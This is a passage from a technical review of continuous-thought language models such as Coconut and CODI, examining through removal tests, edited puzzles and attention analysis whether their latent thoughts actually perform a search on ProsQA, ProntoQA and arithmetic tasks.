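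Even at $k = 0$, where Coconut uses no continuous thoughts and writes out the whole chain, it answers more accurately and makes up fewer rules than the model trained only on explicit chains. Hao and colleagues credit its training, in which it often has to continue without seeing the previous steps and so must learn to plan further ahead. A model that always sees those steps can concentrate on the next one.

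The twenty-point lead over written reasoning also depends partly on the use of GPT-2. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-1B, a larger pretrained model, explicit chain of thought reached 95.2% and Coconut 97.6%. With the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got 98.3% for chain of thought and 100% for Coconut. Pretrained models of that size rarely make mistakes on these graphs, even with written reasoning.

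### What plain uncertainty would produce

Coconut's loss encourages a model to spread its probability when it can't distinguish the right node from the others. Suppose two names look equally likely for the next written step. If the model puts all its probability on one of them, the loss is zero half the time and infinite the other half. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss is always $\log 2$, or about 0.69. In such cases, training therefore pushes the model towards similar probabilities, such as 0.33 and 0.32, whatever its thoughts contain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also find it unsurprising that Coconut can continue in words after a few thoughts, because most of its training stages mix thoughts with written steps.

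The probabilities also do not come from the thoughts alone, because the model can attend to the entire question as it writes its next step and look up Alex's categories there. The thoughts might serve only as a count, with one thought meaning that the second step is due and two meaning that the third is due. The model could then work out the rest from the question. Pause tokens could serve the same purpose, so the natural control is to draw the same tree for the model trained with them. If that model also favoured lempus and grimpus after one token and rorpus after two, the tree would not be evidence about continuous thoughts. A stricter test would stop the continuation from attending to the question, so that any knowledge of the candidates had to pass through the thoughts. A failure would mean little, though, unless the model had been trained under that restriction.

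Calling the probabilities values is also a stretch, because they are closer to a forecast of the next word in the reference solution. Tom can reach lempus from terpus through brimpus, or by a longer route through gerpus and then brimpus. A value function that measured whether a node leads to the answer would rate gerpus and brimpus equally. But the reference solution takes the short route, so training lowers the probability of gerpus. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so they can't all be high even when several nodes lead to the answer.

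Cui and colleagues ran a similar experiment on arithmetic, using GPT-2 and a modified version of Coconut that continues training on the earlier stages. They let the model take a few latent steps, then sampled 100 continuations in words. For comparison, they also sampled continuations after fixing the same number of written steps. The samples contained an average of 18.75 different next steps after one latent step, compared with 3.68 after one written step, so the latent step narrowed the model's options less.

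The number of different next steps rose to 20.38 after two latent steps and fell to 15.84 after five. Cui and colleagues interpret this as implicit pruning, and argue that a true breadth-first search would keep accumulating possibilities. The decline is weak evidence on its own, since all the valid routes through an arithmetic problem end at the same number. Their accuracy figures are more informative. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 samples was correct on 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% after one written step, but the most common answer was right about 44% of the time in both cases. After five steps, it was right 39.4% of the time with latent steps and 43.6% with written ones. A school word problem seldom has nineteen sensible next steps, so much of the variety is probably error. A written prefix also rules out alternatives by design, so the comparison can't distinguish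 a thought that encodes several options from one that leaves the next step undecided.

### Delaying commitment

Hao and colleagues argue that latent reasoning helps because it lets the model put off early choices, which are hard to judge. This argument doesn't depend on what the vector contains. In Alex's puzzle, sterpus is a dead end that the model can dismiss at once, and it gets a probability of only 0.01. Lempus, grimpus and zhorpus all lead to other nodes, which the model would have to follow to find out which branch contains the answer.

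This was tested on the full test set by comparing the probabilities of correct and incorrect nodes at different heights, where height is a node's distance from a leaf (a node with no outgoing arrows). Near the leaves, the model gives correct nodes high probabilities and incorrect ones low probabilities. Higher up, the two groups are harder to tell apart. On this account, each latent step moves the decision closer to the leaves, where the model better separates correct nodes from incorrect ones.

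In a figure caption, the paper defines height as the longest distance to a leaf, but in the text it uses the shortest. Tom's terpus has height 3 by the first definition and 1 by the second. The argument works only with the longest distance, because following an arrow always reduces it by at least one. The shortest distance can stay the same or even grow. Brimpus, for example, is one step below terpus and also has a shortest distance of 1. Under either definition, the result describes which nodes are hard for the model to judge, and it would probably hold whether the model used thoughts, pause tokens or neither.

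Delayed commitment fits how the variants behave. As $k$ grows, the answers become more accurate, and the model invents fewer rules and ends at fewer wrong categories. Part of the improvement in the paths comes from the scoring, because a model that writes only an answer can't invent a rule, and Hao and colleagues count a partial path as correct if some valid beginning would complete it. The scoring doesn't explain the improvement in the answers. But a larger $k$ means both more thoughts and fewer written steps, and either could be responsible. Fewer written steps seem to account for most of the improvement, because the model trained in stages without thoughts never commits to an intermediate node and still reaches 95.5%.

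Later work by Zhu and colleagues, including Hao and several of his co-authors, offers evidence that the thoughts themselves carry a search. They trained a two-layer network from scratch that was almost perfect on ProsQA with Coconut, but solved only about 75% of the problems with written steps or with no steps. A twelve-layer network reached 83% with written steps. They didn't test a network trained in stages without thoughts, so the accuracy figures can't show whether the improvement came from the thoughts or the staged training. But they also examined the thought vectors and attention patterns directly, and a two-layer network has much less room for a search within a single pass than the twelve-layer GPT-2.

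## Taking the thoughts away: does the answer depend on them?

When researchers remove thoughts from Coconut and CODI models built on pretrained language models, the answer often changes on arithmetic word problems but almost never on ProntoQA and ProsQA, even when they remove every thought.

Removing the thoughts can change the answer even if they held nothing the model needed, because removal can give the model an input unlike those in its training, where the later stages always supply the full number of thoughts.

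### Stopping early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI models to use six thoughts, then inserted the closing marker after zero to five of them and made the model answer immediately. They recorded two numbers for each problem. The first match is the smallest number of thoughts at which the model gives the same answer as it does with all six, whether or not that answer is correct. The stable match is the smallest number from which the answer stays the same. Suppose a model answers Carmen's problem with 40, 30, 70, 80, 70 and 70 after zero to five thoughts, and with 70 after six. Its first match comes at two thoughts and its stable match at four.

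For models that reason in words, they removed whole written steps instead. The table gives the average stable match as a percentage of the full reasoning.

| Task | Base model | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | GPT-2 | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ProntoQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ProsQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
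| GSM8k-Aug | GPT-2 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GSM8k-Aug | Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |

On the two logic tasks, written reasoners need 47% to 98% of their steps, while latent reasoners need almost none of their thoughts. The GPT-2 Coconut model never changed its answer to a ProsQA puzzle, no matter where its thoughts were cut. The comparison is a little unfair on ProsQA, because the last written step names the answer and the model can learn to copy it. This doesn't affect the latent models' results.

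Thoughts that don't change the answer could still be useful, for example by making the model more confident in it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by measuring the probability of the final answer with different numbers of thoughts. On the logic tasks, this probability averages close to 1 from the start, while on arithmetic it rises with more thoughts.

These results also support the view that Coconut's ProsQA answers improved in Hao and colleagues' experiment because the model wrote fewer steps, not because it had more thoughts. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe made the model answer immediately, without writing any steps, it did as well with no thoughts as with six.

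On arithmetic, the GPT-2 Coconut model's answer settles after about four of its six thoughts, while the Llama version's settles after fewer than two. The Llama version scores only 35.7%, compared with 30.1% for a Llama model trained to answer directly, so its thoughts may not contribute much even on arithmetic.

### Deleting, averaging and swapping

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues deleted all the thoughts from Coconut models that they had fine-tuned on ProsQA. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two possible answers, so the score didn't depend on whether the model would write something else first. GPT-2 scored 99.0% both with and without its thoughts. Of three sizes of SmolLM2, the largest, with 1.7 billion parameters, stayed at 100%, the middle one fell from 98.7% to 98.0%, and the smallest fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. This last drop, the biggest of the four, amounts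 to three puzzles out of 300. The test can detect dependence, since the same deletion reduced the score of a two-layer model trained from scratch from 94.5% to 13.8%.

Deleting thoughts also shortens the input, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe instead replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, computed over many problems. An average thought is still a fairly normal input for the model, but it contains nothing specific to the problem. Accuracy on ProntoQA and ProsQA changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic, accuracy with GPT-2 fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI, and with Llama it fell by 5.8 and 25.0 points. So on arithmetic, most of these models depend on the content of the thoughts and not just the extra positions.

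The result depends heavily on what replaces the thoughts. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares several replacements in a 14-billion-parameter model that picks chess moves after a series of thoughts. With the thoughts intact, 48% of the model's moves were legal before reinforcement learning and 61% were legal after it. Replacing the thoughts with random noise of the same size, or with one fixed vector, made no detectable difference. Removing them lowered the share of legal moves slightly, while replacing them with zeros lowered it to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. The result with noise suggests that the model didn't depend on the content of its thoughts. A test using only zeros would have made it seem to depend heavily on them, but the model never receives a vector of zeros in normal use.

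The choice of replacement can also mislead on ProsQA. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) replaced all the thoughts of a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing them with average thoughts changed 0.39% of the model's answers and replacing them with noise changed 1.40%, but replacing them with zeros changed 36.91%.

Another test is to give a model real thoughts from a different problem. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. When the models used Coconut, swapping the thoughts changed 8% to 23% of their answers and shifted accuracy by between +0.9 and −3.4 points. When they reasoned in words, swapping the written chains changed 53% to 75% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points. Small targeted changes to the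 vectors also generally had much less effect when made to thoughts than when made to written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders.

The MMLU result is weaker than it looks, because these models learned to produce thoughts on ProntoQA. There is little reason to expect thoughts trained on puzzles about made-up categories to contain anything useful for a law question. The written chains are also an unusually strong comparison, since a chain taken from another question explicitly supports that question's answer. After the swap, two of the four models scored about 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. The experiment does show that a model can have a set of thoughts and make little use of them, but not what happens on a task where training made the thoughts useful.

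### The answer is favoured from the start

If the model doesn't need its thoughts on ProsQA, it must be able to get the answer from the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for signs of this by applying vocabulary projection at each reasoning position and comparing the probabilities of four groups of entities in the puzzle: the correct next node, its wrong neighbours, the final answer, and all other entities.

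A model reasoning in words gives most of the probability to the correct next node at each early step, and to the final answer only at the end. In Coconut, the final answer has the highest probability from step 0 onward. In Tom's puzzle, lempus would be more probable than terpus and brimpus at every step. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that the model finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it from thought to thought.

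The Coconut results come from 300 puzzles and the written-reasoning results from only 50, but the contrast is large enough that this probably doesn't matter. A more important problem is that part of the contrast comes from how the two kinds of step work. At a written step the model is about to name the next node, so its output probabilities are bound to favour that node. At a latent step it doesn't have to name anything, so intermediate nodes could be present in a thought without standing out in this readout. The early appearance of the answer is harder to explain this way, and it agrees with the deletion results.

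On ProntoQA, the correct label has about 93% of the combined probability of "True" and "False" before the first thought. This share falls to about 60% during the thoughts and recovers afterwards, so the model doesn't seem to approach the answer gradually.

### One model that answers in three ways

Comparing Coconut with a separately trained direct model is not quite fair, because a model trained only on questions and answers never sees the written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore adopted a method from Cywiński and colleagues and trained single models that can answer directly, in words, or after continuous thoughts. Markers after the question select the mode. For the Coconut version, the loss is the sum

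$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{thoughts}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}},$$

with equal weights, and the CODI version adds the usual term that compares hidden states at the colon. All three modes thus share the same weights and the same data. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Task | Model | Direct | In words | In thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | Coconut, GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
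| ProntoQA | Coconut, Llama | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| ProntoQA | CODI, GPT-2 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| ProntoQA | CODI, Llama | 93.4 | 99.6 | 93.4 |
| ProsQA | Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2 | 88.2 | 94.2 |
| ProsQA | Coconut, Llama | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| ProsQA | CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 80.0 |
| ProsQA | CODI, Llama | 96.8 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8k-Aug | Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 |
| GSM8k-Aug | Coconut, Llama | 29.2 | 59.4 | 30.1 |
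| GSM8k-Aug | CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
| GSM8k-Aug | CODI, Llama | 36.1 | 53.6 | 33.7 |

On both logic tasks, Coconut scores exactly the same with and without thoughts, and CODI's scores differ by at most 0.4 points. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained separate GPT-2 models on ProsQA, the direct model scored 76.0% and the Coconut model scored 98.0%. With the same training as the Coconut model, the direct mode scores 94.2%, which agrees with Hao and colleagues' result for staged training without thoughts.

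More surprisingly, the arithmetic rows show that thoughts give Coconut almost no advantage over answering directly, even though early stopping and average thoughts both hurt it on arithmetic. Both findings can hold because a model trained to answer directly learns to do the whole calculation in the pass between question and answer. An ordinary Coconut model has six extra positions throughout its later training, so it can use them for part of the calculation. If an experimenter then removes those positions, the rest of the network doesn't do that part.

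Replacing the GPT-2 Coconut model's thoughts with average thoughts lowers its arithmetic score from 33.1% to about 7%. A GPT-2 model trained only to answer directly scores 16.8%. The replacement therefore lowers accuracy by about 26 points, although the Coconut model scores only about 16 points higher than the direct-answer model. A removal test measures how much a particular trained model relies on its thoughts, and a model with different weights might not need them.

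The tie in the table does not show that thoughts never help with arithmetic, because it comes more from a weak latent mode than from a strong direct one. Compared with the separately trained GPT-2 models, the direct mode gained 5.6 points and the latent (Coconut) mode lost 11.0. Sharing the weights among three modes barely changed written reasoning, which scored 41.3% instead of 41.6%. Perhaps the model learned one way of going straight from question to answer and used it in both the direct and latent modes, in which case the latent mode never learned to use its thoughts.

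CODI's results vary more. GPT-2 scores 5.9 points higher with thoughts than when answering directly, while Llama scores 2.4 points lower. Cywiński and colleagues trained the same kind of Llama model and found that it scored 4.9 points higher with thoughts, so even the direction of the difference may depend on details of training. These gaps are all far smaller than the 24.7 points that Shen and colleagues reported between separately trained models.

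### Arithmetic with two options

ProsQA covers a different subject from GSM8k-Aug and also offers two possible answers, whereas GSM8k-Aug asks for a number. To separate the effect of answer format from that of subject, Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of the same GSM8K problems. In the open version, the model has to produce the number. In the choice version, it is given the correct number and a wrong one, and has to answer with the letter of the correct one. At intervals during training, they replaced all the thoughts with noise and counted how many answers changed.

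The share of changed answers rose during training and stayed high in the open version, but fell in the choice version, as it did on ProsQA. Swapping in thoughts from other questions produced the same two trends. Both versions use the same problems, so arithmetic alone can't explain why a model relies on its thoughts. With two numbers to choose from, a model may be able to reject the wrong one because it is too large or doesn't fit the numbers in the question, without working out the right one.

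Coconut was also more accurate than written reasoning on the choice version, where its answers depended less and less on its thoughts. It was less accurate than written reasoning on the open version, where its answers depended on them more. Beating written reasoning on a benchmark therefore does not show that Coconut's answers depend on its thoughts.

Li and colleagues found a similar difference between GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models. This changed 10% to 20% of answers or more for several models on GSM8K, but mostly less than 10% on CommonsenseQA. The effect also varied with the thought's position, often peaking in the middle of the sequence. Some of these changes may come from the unnatural zero vector, as in the chess experiment, and the two tests differ in both subject and format.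 Stopping the reasoning early gave results consistent with this difference, as the number of problems solved levelled off after the first few thoughts on CommonsenseQA but often kept growing up to the sixth on GSM8K.

### Solving the puzzles without a search

Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every ProntoQA problem can be solved with a simple shortcut, which is to choose the category with the most subcategories at each fork. This requires no search, because it never leads to a dead end. It doesn't even require understanding the graph, because categories with more subcategories also appear more often in the text.

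One of the training problems asks whether Max is not wooden. Max is a vumpus and a lorpus. Two categories follow from vumpus and only one from lorpus, so the rule picks vumpus. Repeating the rule leads to brimpus, grimpus, shumpus and numpus, and the problem states that numpuses are not wooden, so Max is not wooden. This example can be solved even more quickly by noticing that "yumpus" appears only in the rival statement, that each yumpus is wooden, while "numpus" appears in four statements. Dilgren and Wiegreffe claim only that models could use the counting rule, not that they do.

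ProsQA has no such obvious rule, but Jin and colleagues tested for shortcuts by editing the graphs. In Tom's puzzle, an edit might change "Every brimpus is a lempus" to "Every brimpus is a scrompus", which changes the correct answer from lempus to scrompus. They used breadth-first search to check that each edit made the old answer unreachable and the new one reachable, and obtained 405 pairs of original and edited puzzles from the 500 test puzzles. In the rest, no single edit removed every route to the original answer.

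Call the original puzzle $x$ with answer $A$, and the edited one $x'$ with answer $B$. Their measure is the probability that a model follows the edit, given that it solved the original:

$$\Pr\big(\hat{y}(x') = B \mid \hat{y}(x) = A\big).$$

GPT-2 with written reasoning followed 72.5% of the edits. Coconut followed 16.6%, CODI 3.8%, and a model trained to answer directly 0.3%. Coconut had the highest accuracy of the four on the original puzzles. When it failed to follow an edit, it usually kept giving the old answer, even though no chain of statements led to that answer anymore.

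On a set of 345 puzzles, late in training, Coconut was right 96.8% of the time after edits that left the answer unchanged and 20.9% of the time after edits that changed it, so the edits did not simply confuse the model. A model that ignored the edited statement would produce this pattern. It is less clear what Coconut relies on instead. It may pick up on which categories tend to occur near each other in the graph. The generator keeps the ancestors of the two options partly separate, and changing one arrow leaves most of that separation in place.

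Between epochs 11 and 20, as training went from two thoughts to three, Coconut's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of edits it followed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The average ProsQA solution has 3.8 steps, so with two thoughts the model still writes out a good part of the route, and with three there is often little or nothing left to write. The model may therefore have followed more edits earlier because of the written steps, not the thoughts. When Jin and colleagues postponed the switch to fully latent reasoning, the drop in edits followed also came later. Adding direct training targets for the thoughts made the model follow more edits in the later stages, probably because by the end of training ordinary Coconut rewards only the right answer.

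Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, they altered the MMLU training questions so that option C was correct about 75% of the time, then tested a Coconut model on questions without this bias. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original questions. In another experiment, they used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and added a passage to each question that discussed the correct answer at length without identifying it as the answer. A model trained with these passages was right almost 100% of the time when the test passage discussed the correct answer, 13% without a passage, and almost never when the passage discussed a wrong answer.

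They suggest that Coconut encourages shortcuts, partly because HotpotQA errors jumped from 20% after the first epoch, when the model still reasoned in words, to nearly 100% from the second epoch on, when training introduced continuous thoughts. But the second epoch also gave the model another pass through data in which the planted passage always pointed to the answer. They compared Coconut models trained on different data, so they can't separate the effect of the thoughts from the effect of the bias. A model trained to reason in words on the same passages might have learned the same shortcut. The experiments do show that Coconut's training offers little protection against a shortcut when the data contain one.

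### Could the model be searching anyway?

Removal tests can't rule out search altogether, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge. The model might search while it processes the question, before the first thought. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues likewise note that a model may have learned to carry out the latent steps inside its layers.

A twelve-layer network has enough layers to do this on graphs of ProsQA's size. In one layer, a position that contains "every terpus is a brimpus" could fetch "every brimpus is a lempus" from elsewhere and record that a terpus is a lempus. The next layer could join two such links into a chain of four steps, and the one after that could reach eight, more than the six steps in ProsQA's longest solutions. This is harder because each position can attend only to earlier text, but the markers come after the question and can attend to the whole problem.

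If the model found its answers by searching within its layers, it would be doing a real search without needing the thoughts. The edited puzzles are evidence against this, though. A search in the layers would encounter the changed arrow just as a search in the thoughts would, yet Coconut followed only about one edit in six. Search could explain those cases, or the model could combine a weak search with a stronger shortcut that usually determines the answer. But a reliable search probably doesn't explain the 97% to 99% accuracy on the original puzzles.

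The model might also search with its thoughts when it has them and use another method when it doesn't. Early stopping and deletion can't detect this. A better test keeps the thoughts in place and changes what they contain. Jin and colleagues did this by exchanging thoughts between the original and edited versions of the same puzzle. If the thoughts carried the result of a search, the model should often have switched to the other version's answer, but its answers rarely changed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe filled the thought positions with average thoughts, and ProsQA accuracy didn't change.

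There may be a few exceptions. Among the 500 test puzzles, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found 17 that fine-tuned Coconut solved with its thoughts and got wrong without them. In these, the final answer did not dominate from the start. It had only about 25% to 35% of the probability, while entities that were neither the answer nor close to the current node had about 70%. The model may need its thoughts to solve such puzzles. But a model this unsure could change its answer after almost any disturbance, and a search frontier would not contain such a high share of unrelated entities.

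## Small models trained from scratch: where superposition is measured

Fine-tuned GPT-2 answers ProsQA puzzles equally well with or without its continuous thoughts. But in small networks trained only on the puzzles' graphs, early thoughts encode several candidate nodes at once, and deleting the thoughts sharply reduces accuracy.

### A smaller version of the puzzle

Zhu and colleagues tested their construction by training a GPT-2-style network from random weights, with two layers, eight attention heads and a width of 768. They kept only the ProsQA problems that take three or four steps, which left 14,785 for training and 419 for testing. They gave every node its own token, as in the construction.

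This brings the network close to the theorem's assumptions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained similar networks with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Forty embeddings can easily be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, with room left for the two buffers that the construction needs.

The network also has to predict less during training than in Hao and colleagues' version. At stage $i$, it produces $i$ thoughts and then predicts only the $i$-th node on the reference path, not the rest of the solution. Once the stage number exceeds the length of the solution, it has to give the answer. After 300 epochs, the network solves nearly every test problem, many more than even the twelve-layer network that reasons in words.

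### Where the attention goes

In layer 1, the trained network copies the hand-built one. Each edge marker puts nearly all its attention on the edge's source and target.

Zhu and colleagues added up the attention each edge receives across the eight heads in layer 2 while the network produces a thought. They call an edge reachable if the search has already reached its source. Frontier edges are reachable edges that start at the newest nodes, and optimal edges are frontier edges on the path to the answer. The table gives the average per edge.

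| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Optimal | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At step 1, every reachable edge starts at the root, and these edges get about fifty times as much attention as the others. The ratio falls to about 2.4 by step 4, partly because the network gives less attention to edges it has already followed. Frontier edges still get five times as much attention as unreachable ones at that step. The hand-built network spreads its attention evenly over all reachable edges, while the trained one gives extra attention to edges from the newest nodes and, among those, to the right one. Attention varies a lot between individual edges, and at step 4 the standard deviation for frontier edges is 0.95, which is larger than their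 average.

### What the thoughts contain

Zhu and colleagues tested which nodes a thought holds by taking its dot product with each node's embedding, as the lemma suggests. They trained with three random seeds. The runs agreed closely, and the results here are their averages.

| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
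| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Optimal | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

The thoughts clearly separate reachable nodes from unreachable ones, but they don't match the lemma's formula, which gives every node reached so far the same weight. One difference is that older nodes get less weight. After one step, the reachable nodes are the root and its children. The children average 5.20 and the whole group averages 3.64, so if the root has two or three children, its own score must be close to zero. The thought is therefore closer to a search frontier than to a list of everything reached. The training explains this, because the target is always a node exactly $i$ steps from the root and older nodes don't help predict it.

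The weight also shifts towards the optimal node, and because the frontier average includes that node, it overstates how strongly the others are present. If the frontier always had four nodes, one of them optimal, the three wrong candidates would average about 4.7, 1.8, 0.7 and −0.1 over the four thoughts. On the fourth thought, they would look no different from unreachable nodes. If the frontier had eight nodes, the wrong candidates would still average 1.2 on the fourth thought. The first thought certainly holds wrong candidates alongside the right one, and the second very probably does too, but by the fourth there may be little left except the answer. That would mean the search prunes heavily, as it also appeared to in Hao and colleagues' probabilities.

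The evidence also doesn't show whether the network keeps exploring wrong branches. A frontier node at step 2 may be a child of the right first node or of a wrong one, and the averages mix the two, as do those for frontier edges in the attention table. A network that followed only the right branch, and gave weight to several of that branch's next nodes, would also raise the frontier averages.

### Targets drawn at random from the frontier

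Zhu and colleagues suspected that optimal nodes might score higher only because the training targets always lie on the right path. They therefore trained another network whose target at stage $i$ was a random node exactly $i$ steps from the root. This network also solved nearly every problem, and its thoughts had a similar distribution of scores, with optimal nodes again scoring higher than the rest of the frontier.

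This rules out the path targets as the only source of the preference, but Zhu and colleagues leave the actual source open. One possible source is the final answer, which both networks eventually learn to give. That part of the training rewards any change to the thoughts that keeps the right branch strong.

In the control, a random target often lies beyond a wrong first step, so the network can fit such targets only by expanding wrong branches too. The ordinary network had similar scores, which suggests that it also expands them.

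The random-target network's thoughts contain the whole frontier, as expected. An even spread over the frontier minimises its average loss, so the network is trained almost directly to produce superposition. The ordinary network is more interesting because it gives wrong nodes high scores even though it never had one as a target.

### Why one correct path teaches several

A network has to look several steps ahead to pick the next node on the shortest path, but it can find all the nodes one step away just by matching the nodes in its current thought with the sources of edges. If a two-layer network learns only to find the nodes one step away, it can barely distinguish between them, and its loss is lowest when it spreads its probability over them. Coconut then feeds the whole vector back instead of a single choice.

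*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that analyses this training mathematically, uses the same matrix for input and output. A node's score in the loss is therefore the dot product of its embedding with the thought, which is the quantity in the table of node scores. So the superposition starts out as ordinary uncertainty about the next node, and it becomes a search if layer 2 then expands every node in the vector.

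The follow-up proves when training produces this spread, but for a much simpler network. It assumes that layer 1 already copies sources and targets, that the embeddings are orthonormal, and that the current thought is an exact, evenly weighted sum of the nodes reached so far. Layer 2 has no feed-forward filter and uses raw attention scores without a softmax. The only number left to learn is $\mu$, which Zhu and colleagues call the index-matching logit. It measures how strongly a thought attends to an edge whose source it contains. Each node could have its own $\mu$, but randomly relabelling the nodes during training keeps them equal.

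Let $K$ be the number of nodes reached so far, and let $d_v$ be the number of edges that lead to node $v$ from those nodes. The score of $v$ in the next thought is

$$\xi_v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\big(\mathbb{1}[v \text{ already reached}] + \mu\, d_v\big).$$

Training starts at $\mu = 0$. When the target is the next node on the correct path, $\mu$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{\mu} = \frac{\alpha}{n\sqrt{K}}\big(d_\star - F(\mu)\big),$$

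where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $n$ is the number of nodes in the graph and $d_\star$ is the value of $d_v$ for the correct next node. $F(\mu)$ is the average of $d_v$ over all nodes, weighted by the probabilities that the network currently gives them. So $\mu$ grows for as long as the correct node has more incoming edges than the network's average guess, and it stops when the two are equal.

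As $\mu$ grows, $F(\mu)$ increases towards the highest $d_v$ of any node. If some wrong node has more incoming edges than the correct one, $F$ reaches $d_\star$ at a finite $\mu$, and $\mu$ stays bounded. If the correct node has the most incoming edges, or ties for the most, $\mu$ grows without limit.

The graph from the earlier worked example shows the bounded case once it has an extra edge, $b \to c$. After one step, the search has reached $r$, $a$ and $b$. Two edges now lead to $c$ and one leads to $d$. Suppose that $d$ is the correct next node and that training uses only relabelled copies of this graph. Raising $\mu$ lifts $d$ above the unreachable nodes $x$ and $e$, which lowers the loss. It also lifts $c$ twice as fast as $d$, which eventually raises the loss. The two effects balance at $\mu \approx 1.15$, and the next thought then has these weights before any rescaling:

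| Node | $r$ | $a$, $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $x$, $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.58 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

The thought contains the correct node, at half the weight of the competing node. With these scores, the network would assign $c$ about twice the probability of $d$. If $\mu$ were 10, the ratio would be about 320.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a balance between exploration and exploitation. When $\mu$ is near zero, the network treats all edges alike and doesn't search. When $\mu$ is very large, the network commits to whichever node has the most incoming edges, which is a poor guide to where the answer is. At moderate values, it continues to consider several branches. They also prove that $\mu$ grows without limit if the loss accepts any reachable node instead of one correct node.

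### Does the theory explain the experiment?

To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on graphs with randomly relabelled nodes. As a stand-in for $\mu$, they tracked the difference between the attention logits (the scores before the softmax) on frontier edges and on all other edges. For the first thought, this difference rose and levelled off at around 60 after about 125 epochs. In a network trained to predict any frontier node, the difference reached much higher values and was still rising after 150 epochs. They take both results to confirm the theorem.

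The match is weaker than it looks. When the network produces its first thought, the search has reached only the root, so no node has more than one incoming edge from the reached set. The correct node therefore always ties for the highest count, and in that case the theorem predicts unlimited growth, not a plateau.

The simplified network can't explain the difference between the two losses at this step either. If the root has $b$ children, they all have the same score and therefore the same probability $p$. The ordinary loss is $-\log p$ and the any-frontier-node loss is $-\log(bp)$. These differ by the constant $\log b$, so they have the same gradient, and $\mu$ should grow identically under both. Something the simplified network leaves out must cause both the plateau and the difference, possibly the softmax in the attention or the real network's ability to tell the children apart.

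The theory may do better at later steps, where the number of incoming edges varies. Its condition is also easier to meet there than it seems. In a mixed collection of graphs, $\mu$ stays bounded if even one graph has a wrong node with more incoming edges than the correct one, because the downward pull from that graph persists as $\mu$ grows while the upward pull from the others fades.

A large logit may not do any harm. It can't at the first step, because the root's children stay tied however large $\mu$ becomes. Over whole problems, the network with the fast-growing logit scored 99.0% and the ordinary one scored 96.2%. The difference may be noise, since the ordinary settings gave 98.8% in the follow-up's comparison of hyperparameters, but these results show no sign that a large logit makes the network discard the right branch.

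The same experiment also provides better evidence of a search. During the second stage, training had not yet required more than two thoughts, but the network's attention already picked out the frontier edges on the third and fourth. The network seems to have learned a general rule for expanding nodes rather than a separate rule for each step.

The network then learns to read out the answer within a few epochs, using the same principle as the construction. The trained networks raise the scores of the two candidates in three different ways. In one, the positions that hold the thoughts also copy the two candidates from the question and pass them to the answer marker.

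### Deleting the thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues projected their small networks' thoughts onto the vocabulary, as they had with fine-tuned GPT-2, where the final answer dominated from the start. In the two-layer networks, the correct next node gets the most probability at the intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours keep a substantial share. The distribution moves along the path from one thought to the next.

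The wrong neighbours in this analysis are the other nodes that the current node on the path points to. In Tom's puzzle, they would include fompus at the second step. At the third step, a breadth-first search would also hold yerpus, reached through fompus, but the analysis would count yerpus as unrelated. The result therefore shows that a thought can hold several options at a fork, but not that the network continues searching from the wrong ones.

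Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained some networks to write out the solution before training them with Coconut. The pattern persisted, with slightly more probability on the correct node. They infer that prior training on next-token prediction is not the only reason superposition disappears in pretrained models. That prior training used the same small puzzle, though, so it is a mild version of GPT-2's pretraining.

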